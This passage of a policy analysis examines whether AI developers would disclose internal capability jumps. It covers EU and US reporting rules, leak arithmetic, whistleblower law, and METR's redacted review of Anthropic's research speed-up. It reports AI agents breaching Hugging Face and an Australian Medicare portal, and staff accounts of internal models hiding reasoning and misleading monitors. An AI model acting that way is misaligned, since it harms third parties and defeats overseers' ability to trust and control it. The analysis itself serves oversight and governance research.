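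The same recital, however, excludes a developer's own model when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The developer could argue that its model only helps researchers, but regulators could answer that the company's next product depends on that research. If all the staff who use the model work in California, the developer could also argue that this use doesn't count, because own use counts only if it takes place in the EU.

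The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper thought this exemption was meant for systems such as experimental models for safety studies, and that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

If the Act does apply, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the 10²⁵ threshold. Because the threshold concerns computing power, the notice might be due well before anyone measured a doubling in research speed. Most of the detail about managing risk is in a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

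The code requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But they must send the Commission a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. That report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models, so the Commission might not learn of this use until release. If a developer never releases a model, the Commission would get no such report and would mainly see the company's general safety framework.

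Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on their severity. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, about 1,500 times California's maximum. By early December 2026, no penalty for failing to report an internal model had become public under the EU's or California's rules.

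### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

Kwon and Casper traced the weakness to product safety law, in which a company develops, tests and then sells a product, and the regulator steps in at the point of sale. An internal model may never reach that point. It can go from experiment to everyday tool without a specific deployment date. Kwon and Casper compared the rules of the EU, California and New York with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they all stood in January 2026.

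Kwon and Casper found three gaps. Rules may not clearly cover internal use. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying models without complying would apply only when a model left the company. California and New York do cover internal use, but neither defines "extensive" internal use. This matters less for the March case than they suggest, because the word appears in the rules on what a framework must describe, while the duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

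Rules that check a model at fixed dates also miss changes made between those dates. Kwon and Casper imagined a developer that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily through February, adding training and tools. Each change is too small to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria, but by March the system may be much more capable. A doubling of research speed could go unreported in the same way if it came from 30 small improvements instead of one new model.

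Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, and this gap is the hardest to close. Even an official who can demand documents has to know which company to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper pointed out that California and New York require summaries instead of test results and provide no independent way to check the summaries.

They gave several reasons for the gaps. It is hard to write a rule that separates research from use when the same model is used for both, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. Competition also discourages the slow, costly security that a valuable internal model needs.

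Kwon and Casper described several possible reforms and their drawbacks. A law could apply whenever a company relies on a model for important work, which would cover the March model, but officials would have to rely on the company's account of how it uses the model. A limit on the total computing power spent running a model would be easier to check, but it could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could require continuous records and inspect them on site, as American nuclear inspectors do, if they could hire people able to understand the records. Penalties could rise with a company's revenue, and executives who knowingly misreport internal models could be personally liable. Kwon and Casper noted that none of these penalties works unless someone detects the violation.

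### What a fuller report would contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what reports like California's should contain. The reports would cover any model whose work shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. Definitions that cover only models kept entirely inside the company leave a loophole, because they exempt models that are also sold.

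| Category | What developers would disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are far ahead, scores on a few tests of AI research skill, and the share of internal computing power that runs them | Rivals learn about strategy or a new training run, and may shift their own computing power to research |
| Usage | Which tasks models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Rivals learn workflows and new uses, and weak oversight attracts criticism |
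| Safety measures | Monitoring and other safeguards, how the developer tried to defeat them, and scores on tests for misconduct | Attackers or a misbehaving model learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how staff report problems, and how often the company reviews its rules | Poor practices damage the company's reputation, so it may avoid looking for them |

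They thought developers could manage most of these risks by publishing general summaries and giving details to regulators or trusted reviewers in confidence. A developer that didn't want to reveal how many chips it used for research could publish a normalised figure, such as a statement that internal use had doubled since January. They conceded that confidentiality can't protect a company from a regulator who reads the report and finds its practices inadequate.

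They also expected developers to object to the whole list, so they chose four items that would be useful and fairly easy to provide: where internal models differ from public ones, which safeguards are in place, which worrying behaviour the developer watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process human experts review.

The March developer would have to report under this plan, since Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. They preferred a separate regular report to a section in the system card for a new release, because research that leads to no release would otherwise go unreported. The developer's answers would reveal that the model worked alone for long periods and scored well on research tests. But no question covers how much faster the company's research has become, so the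 developer could answer them all without disclosing the doubling, though a careful reader might suspect it.

They recognised that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but thought developers had only weak incentives to mislead, because a written claim could embarrass the company later if it proved false. This seems optimistic for confidential summaries. Few people will read them, and the maximum penalties in the American laws are trivial compared with the value of a research lead.

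### How a confidential duty changes the decision

A compulsory summary keeps the news from rivals, as a voluntary confidential briefing does, but it also makes reporting routine. If one company asks for an urgent meeting, officials will guess that something important has happened. They can't infer this from the mere filing of a summary if every large developer files one every three months.

A reporting duty also makes silence riskier, because several employees have to write and approve a summary, and some of them have legal protection if they report a false one to the authorities. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to brief officials, raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 80 percent would raise the average cost of silence from $15 billion to $24 billion. Telling officials would then be the better choice if the chance of a friendly response were above 15 percent, instead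 of 37.5 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a duty can matter even when the fine is tiny.

The written record adds to this pressure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that told the emergency office in May that its model might escape control could not safely tell the public in June that it saw no such danger. Investors suing a listed developer could also try to obtain the summary as evidence of what its managers knew.

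A reporting duty can reduce disclosure if developers respond by measuring less. Charnock and colleagues worried that pressure to publish governance information would discourage companies from examining their own practices. California's summary requirement raises the same concern, because developers have to summarise only the assessments they have made. The compulsory framework limits this risk, but developers write it themselves.

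The duty also doesn't affect what customers and shareholders infer from the company's silence, since they don't know what is in the summary. Developers report confidentially on models they use internally but publicly on models they release, which gives them a small extra reason not to release a model. The reason is small because the leading developers already published system cards before any law required them to.

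### How little a developer can lawfully report

In May 2027, the developer might write to California that it had assessed the internal use of its models under its published framework, that staff were using them more for research, and that its safeguards kept the risk of losing control low. All of this could be true, but the summary would leave out the doubling and all test results. SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail.

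To punish the omission, the attorney general would have to learn of the doubling, then persuade a court that it was material to catastrophic risk and that leaving it out made the summary misleading or noncompliant. The case would be much easier to bring if the developer's own framework named a doubling as a danger sign.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if an agency hired a developer to study encryption and the contract required secrecy, the developer could leave that work out of its California summary. The RAISE Act has no such clause, though federal secrecy law might have the same effect.

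The federal government could also override the state laws entirely. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described it as a threat to SB 53. SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it. The Illinois law defers more narrowly, as developers can satisfy its rules by complying with corresponding federal AI safety requirements that the state has designated. Under either law, a developer's duty to report an internal jump could come to depend on a federal standard that doesn't yet exist.

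## Leaks, insiders and incidents

A developer that sends regulators a nearly empty summary may still fail to keep a capability jump secret. An employee may talk to a reporter, a draft announcement may end up on a public server, or the model may do something that outsiders notice. If the news is likely to come out anyway, the developer gains less by staying silent. When it does come out, the developer suffers the harm of disclosure without choosing the date or the wording, and also looks deceitful.

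### How long a group can keep a secret

Suppose each person who knows about a capability jump has a 1 percent chance of revealing it each month, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The probability that n insiders all stay quiet for m months is then 0.99 to the power n × m. For a six-month secret, that is about 30 percent with twenty insiders (0.99¹²⁰) and about 5 percent with fifty (0.99³⁰⁰).

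In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to brief officials, a friendly response was worth $10 billion and a takeover cost $30 billion. Briefing them is the better choice if the chance of a friendly response is more than 75 percent of the chance that the secret would otherwise hold. The last column of the table applies this rule to six months of silence.

| Insiders | Secret holds 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Chance of a friendly response that makes telling worthwhile |
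|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 74% | 55% | Over 55% |
| 20 | 82% | 55% | 30% | 9% | Over 22% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | Over 4% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Almost any |

With five insiders, the developer needs better-than-even odds of a friendly response before it tells officials. With 50 it needs hardly any.

Secrets are much easier to keep for a short time. Fifty insiders have a 47 percent chance of keeping one for six weeks, about the time Anthropic took to announce Mythos Preview. A leak in the fifth month also doesn't erase the lead the developer built in the first four. A company that only wants a head start can therefore accept a high chance of eventual exposure.

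### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 1 percent rate is invented, and people in one company don't decide independently. Suppose that half of all secret projects have contented teams whose members never talk, while members of the other half each have a 2 percent chance a month of talking. The average rate is still 1 percent, but a project with 50 insiders now has about a 50 percent chance of staying secret for six months, instead of 5 percent, because the contented teams always keep the secret. An employer that hires loyal people and listens to their complaints can therefore keep a secret much longer than the table implies. A secret can also come out sooner than the table implies, since a dismissal or an accident may anger a whole team in the same week.

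Share ownership gives staff a financial reason to keep quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few employees would take that risk, but one who does can reveal a concealed capability jump.

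Insiders also include people outside the company, such as customers who test a model early. Anthropic already had such customers when the public learned of Mythos.

### The Mythos drafts

On 26 March 2026, Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. They included a draft blog post that announced Claude Mythos and called it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing system, closed off the files and confirmed the same day that the model existed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

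Anthropic confirmed less than the draft contained. Its spokesperson described "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". According to the draft, the model was far ahead of every other AI model in cyber capabilities, and a wave of similar models would outpace the people defending computer systems. The leak therefore revealed Anthropic's assessment of the danger as well as the model's name. But the draft was marketing copy, so its superlatives are weaker evidence than an internal test report would have been.

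Anthropic was already preparing to announce Mythos when the draft post leaked. The draft had headings and a publication date, and the official announcement came 12 days after the leak. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) noted two versions of the post under different names, Mythos and Capybara, so the company was apparently still choosing a name. The case shows that a developer can lose control of the timing of an announcement by accident. It provides little evidence about whether a developer could hide a model it never meant to announce, since nobody would have drafted a blog post about it.

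Another of the exposed files described a private retreat in England where Anthropic planned to let some customers, the chief executives of large European companies, try unreleased Claude capabilities.

Leaks like this are common in the technology industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, recalled that Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch in 2018. She also warned that AI coding tools make it easier to find files that companies have exposed by mistake. Days after the Mythos story, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported on 31 March in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

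### How the market reacted

Anthropic was not publicly traded in March, so the leak affected other companies' share prices instead. On 27 March an exchange-traded fund of cybersecurity companies fell 4.5 percent, according to CNBC figures relayed by The Indian Express. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and SentinelOne each lost about 6 percent, and Tenable lost 9 percent. Investors seem to have feared that a model so good at finding software flaws would replace some of these companies' products.

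The bank Berenberg doubted that the fall made sense, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform. Berenberg said the functions under discussion were "not new in principle" because Claude already helped programmers find and fix security flaws, and it expected incremental advances from the new model.

The sell-off shows that news of an internal jump can matter to investors in companies that had no part in building the model. Staff who knew about Mythos in February could have used that information to bet against cybersecurity shares, the kind of trade a court punished in the Panuwat case. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will ignore the effect of its silence on these investors and on customers choosing security software at the time.

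### The model behind the Hugging Face attack

A security incident brought an unreleased OpenAI model to public attention. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, TechCentral.ie reported. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it did not name. Until then, the company had not told the public about that model's role.

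The description of the model changed as OpenAI investigated. "Pre-release" had suggested that customers would eventually get it, but on 28 July OpenAI said it was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release. By then, OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted researchers' access. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributed the attack primarily to this model and described the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

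Even then the list of models may have been incomplete. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) in July that the company had mentioned two models but had described "a combination of different models". That description was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how many other models there were.

When an incident affects another company, some witnesses have no loyalty to the developer and own none of its shares. Hugging Face had its own reasons to warn its users, and it spoke before OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility. Such outside witnesses are especially important when a developer keeps a model for research, because no launch would reveal the model to the public.

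A developer may also be unable to predict the exposure, because managers who don't know what their model is doing can't judge how soon it will attract attention. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Fortune (2026) traced the first related activity to May, although the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

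The public learned that the model existed and roughly how strong it was, but OpenAI did not give scores that would show whether the prototype continued an existing trend or marked a jump. Still, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported fresh calls for curbs on AI. Officials and the public heard about the model together with evidence of harm, which is a bad way for a developer to introduce a stronger model.

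### The Australian portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review its earlier tests, and it found another breach. In June, an unreleased model researching medical spending had got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of the following dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

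| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
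| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counted the days from 18 June, the US date. Up to 55 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. Some of the early delay is understandable because the review covered billions of test and training runs, but the month after the discovery is harder to excuse.

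OpenAI said it had spent that month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a mailbox meant for tips from the public. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports, but left out the Australian case. Tom's Hardware explained that the framework puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track". This gives the affected organisation time to fix its systems, but the public may hear last about the incidents that matter most to outsiders.

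By October the company had changed its position. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that he also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a rule would reduce OpenAI's freedom to stay silent, but it would also apply to OpenAI's rivals.

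This case concerns the late reporting of an incident, not of a capability. Kwon described the breaches as "not super sophisticated", so Australians would have learned little from an earlier notice about how strong OpenAI's models had become. Managers can also learn of a capability jump sooner, since they can see a model's test scores within days, whereas OpenAI needed a long search to find the breach. But a developer has an obvious duty to warn the victim of a breach. If OpenAI took a month to do that, it would probably feel less hurry to tell the public about a research result that had harmed nobody.

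### What staff told Axios

In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were hard, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

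If 1 percent of insiders leak each month, two dozen people talking in one month would imply about 2,400 insiders. That is a plausible number for two companies with thousands of staff, although some of the sources worked elsewhere and Mills may have gathered their accounts over a longer period. The report is good evidence that a worry shared across a company will become public, but much weaker evidence that a training method known to 20 people would.

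The sources mainly added information about safety, because outsiders already knew that both companies had stronger models. METR had listed three of Anthropic's, and OpenAI had published mathematics produced by an unreleased one. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed that it had such models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

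Politicians responded within hours. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in early trading that day. They had already been sliding toward that price the previous week, and no evidence connects the fall to the article. Even so, the coincidence might make a worried employee who owns shares hesitate to call a reporter.

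### What staff may legally reveal

Non-disparagement agreements forbid employees to criticize the company, even using only public facts, while confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal private information, even if it is flattering. OpenAI backed away from non-disparagement agreements in 2024. An employee who is free to say that a company is moving too fast may still breach a confidentiality agreement by revealing that its newest model has doubled the speed of research.

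Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about confidentiality agreements in an open letter in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The same is true of capability jumps, since a sudden improvement in a model is not illegal.

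Several rules offered some protection or proposed it in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to officials or certain people inside the company |
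| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | In force | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force through national laws | Workers, including contractors | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, and in some cases directly to the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress in early November | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |

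California's whistleblower protection under SB 53 is narrower than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of eligible people and weakened the safeguards. A researcher who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may be the first to see a capability jump and still not qualify for protection. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so the people who spoke to Mills could not rely on it.

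The federal bill would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would help a researcher who believed the company was ignoring a specific danger from a new model, though one who knew only that progress had doubled would have a weaker claim. Anthropic has also given Congress a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers but override some state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

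Trade secrets law creates another obstacle. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who reveals a lawful training method because they think the public should know how fast AI is improving.

Even where a law applies, employees may struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues described a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied that the two were connected and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Other employees who can't tell which account is right may decide it is safer not to speak up.

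### Smaller circles

A developer can improve its odds of keeping a secret by telling fewer people. Cutting the number who know from 50 to five raises the chance of six months' secrecy from 5 to 74 percent under the simple model. OpenAI reportedly did something similar when it sealed off its cryptography work from the rest of the company. This is harder with an AI model that speeds up research, because it is most useful when hundreds of researchers work with it every day. The company could hide the model's scores and training method from most of them, but they would still notice how good it was.

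That constraint weakens as AI does more of the work. If agents can run experiments that once needed 50 people, five people might be enough to supervise them, so fewer people would know the results. But using agents also creates a risk of exposure, as OpenAI discovered in July.

Compartments also affect whether the employees who know about a project are legally protected if they report it. Suppose a developer admits ten pretraining researchers to a secret project but no one from its safety team. The researchers would have something to report but might lack SB 53's protection, which covers the safety staff who were kept out. The developer could therefore limit protected disclosures by choosing who attends meetings, without forbidding anyone from speaking.

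Government work can further limit who knows about a new capability and who can talk about it. An employee who reveals classified information to a reporter may commit a crime, whatever the company's contracts allow. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and control access to their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Suppliers would probably respond by letting fewer people see their best models. The bill would also require them to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about any development that posed an acute national security risk. The Pentagon would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of Congress, so some elected officials could hear of a dangerous capability even if no employee disclosed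 it.

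## Outside reviewers and redacted evidence

The employees who spoke to Mills could describe their worries but could not safely hand over test scores or internal documents, so readers had to take their word. A developer that wants people to believe its account can invite an outside reviewer to examine the data and publish a conclusion. Anthropic let METR do this in 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

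### How a review works

A developer that says its research has doubled in speed is asking outsiders to trust it, and one that publishes the proof gives its rivals the details. A review can support the claim while keeping most of the proof private:

1. The developer gives the reviewer access to data, models or staff, and keeps some things off limits.
2. The two sides agree on confidentiality terms, which settle what the reviewer must keep secret, what the developer may remove from the text, and whether it may block publication.
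3. The reviewer studies the evidence and reaches its own conclusions.
4. The developer reads the draft and redacts it, within the limits that the terms set.
5. The reviewer publishes its conclusions with whatever evidence remains, and describes what is missing if the terms allow.

The terms of an outside review can matter as much as the reviewer's access. If a developer can block publication of any review, the public may see only the favorable ones, just as it may see only the best benchmark scores. If the developer can redact but the reviewer can report the redactions, readers at least know that more evidence exists. In Dye's theory, a firm can withhold bad news because outsiders are unsure whether it has any news to disclose, and reported redactions remove that doubt.

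In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepted that outside scientists will generally have to trust that reviewers such as METR, where she works, aren't lying. But she wanted reviewers to publish enough evidence that nobody also has to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing it would help people spot reviewers who are too friendly to the companies.

How much a reviewer's finding should change outsiders' estimates depends on which finding the developer wanted. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a developer's research has doubled in speed, and a 50 percent chance that the reviewer will report whatever the developer wants. An honest reviewer is right 80 percent of the time. If the developer wants to look slow, only an honest reviewer would report a doubling, so that finding raises the estimated chance of a doubling to 80 percent.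 A finding of no doubling could come from either kind of reviewer, so it lowers the estimate only to 40 percent.

If the developer wants to look fast, the finding that its speed did not double is more believable. Anthropic had reasons to want either finding, since its chief executive was calling for a slowdown while its bankers were selling shares. But it had told the public in August that the speed-up was less than twofold, so it doesn't seem to have been pushing for a high number.

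METR has some protection against pressure because donations fund it. It says on its website's *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It still depends on the companies for access. Experts told Reuters that they worried about reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

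Sharing a developer's secrets with an outside reviewer gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed that the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

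### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, or roughly 27 weeks of work for one person. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it.

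According to a summary that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic gave METR information beyond benchmark scores, including the history of its gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, its spending on AI agents, internal surveys, counts of code written, and records crediting particular staff with particular advances. METR also met often with two researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up. Its interviews excluded especially sensitive topics.

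METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the report's findings depended on the redacted material.

### How fast the models are improving

METR's main benchmark evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

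The unreleased models raised the estimate above the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card. They also helped to rule out the idea that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. The index was rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. Suppose a single jump had added 8 points. By April 2026, six months after the change, the total gain would be 15.5 points with a single jump and 14.5 with the faster rate, which are hard to tell apart. By October 2026, the gains would be 23 and 29 points. The newest models therefore provide the best evidence on this question, and in the autumn Anthropic hadn't released its newest ones.

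The unreleased models' scores don't rule out a mixture of a jump and faster progress. dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's figure with the unreleased models added | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range when it varied its method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
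| METR's figure using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, after a one-time jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The figure of 1.4 fits METR's conclusion least well. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its scores a better guide to real ability.

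The last row is a judgement by the project's staff. Most concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR was less sure about broader work.

METR had expected progress to be hard to accelerate, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and much past progress came from using more computing power. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR ended with a higher estimate than it started with, so the redacted evidence probably pointed toward acceleration.

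### How much of it comes from AI

METR reached its explanation partly by ruling out others. It was confident that Anthropic's training compute hadn't grown faster than before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes other possible causes, including a burst of hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. Any of them could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long.

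METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

The staff polls are easier to describe but much weaker as evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

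People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR timed experienced programmers on real tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools are far better now, and that sort of error alone can't explain a twelvefold gain, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on the number. An informal poll may also attract the people who like the tools most.

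Even a true twelvefold gain for each employee wouldn't make the company's research 12 times as fast. Suppose staff work takes 55 percent of the time needed to improve a model and waiting for experiments takes the other 45 percent. If staff work becomes 12 times as fast, the total time falls to about half (0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.50), and progress doubles. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with many others.

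Although staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, METR saw signs that research done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

### What METR was unsure about

METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. It found no evidence that a shortage of research ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments was a significant limit. Outsiders cannot easily assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also reported little confidence in its latest view of the bottlenecks because that view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

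METR listed reasons why its overall estimate could be wrong in either direction.

| The true speed-up could be higher because | The true speed-up could be lower because |
|---|---|
| Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently | Causes other than AI may explain more of Anthropic's research progress |
| Further automation of research could speed up progress again | The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check |
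| The index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact | Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow |

The last entry on the right matters most for the comparison with other companies. If Anthropic started from a low base, part of its doubling is catching up, and its rivals wouldn't necessarily show the same acceleration.

### What Anthropic said in August

METR published a second document on 5 November, a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public version of the report and a private one, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

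According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. It lowered its confidence in that judgement because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests, so the tests could no longer detect improvement.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, closer to the threshold than the public version. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

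Someone who read "less than two" could reasonably have pictured a speedup of 1.3 times. Anthropic's statement was true, but it gave only an upper bound when the company had an estimate, and that estimate was almost two. Milgrom's skeptical buyer would have guessed that the figure was close to two, since a company whose research had sped up by only 1.3 times had good reason to publish that number.

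In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

### The case for and against the redactions

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

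The loss is greater because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole, and another expert reading the same material might have reached a different conclusion. Cotra had described an ideal of open evidence six weeks earlier, and METR admitted that this report fell short of it.

According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. Besides the commercial reason, he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the matter.

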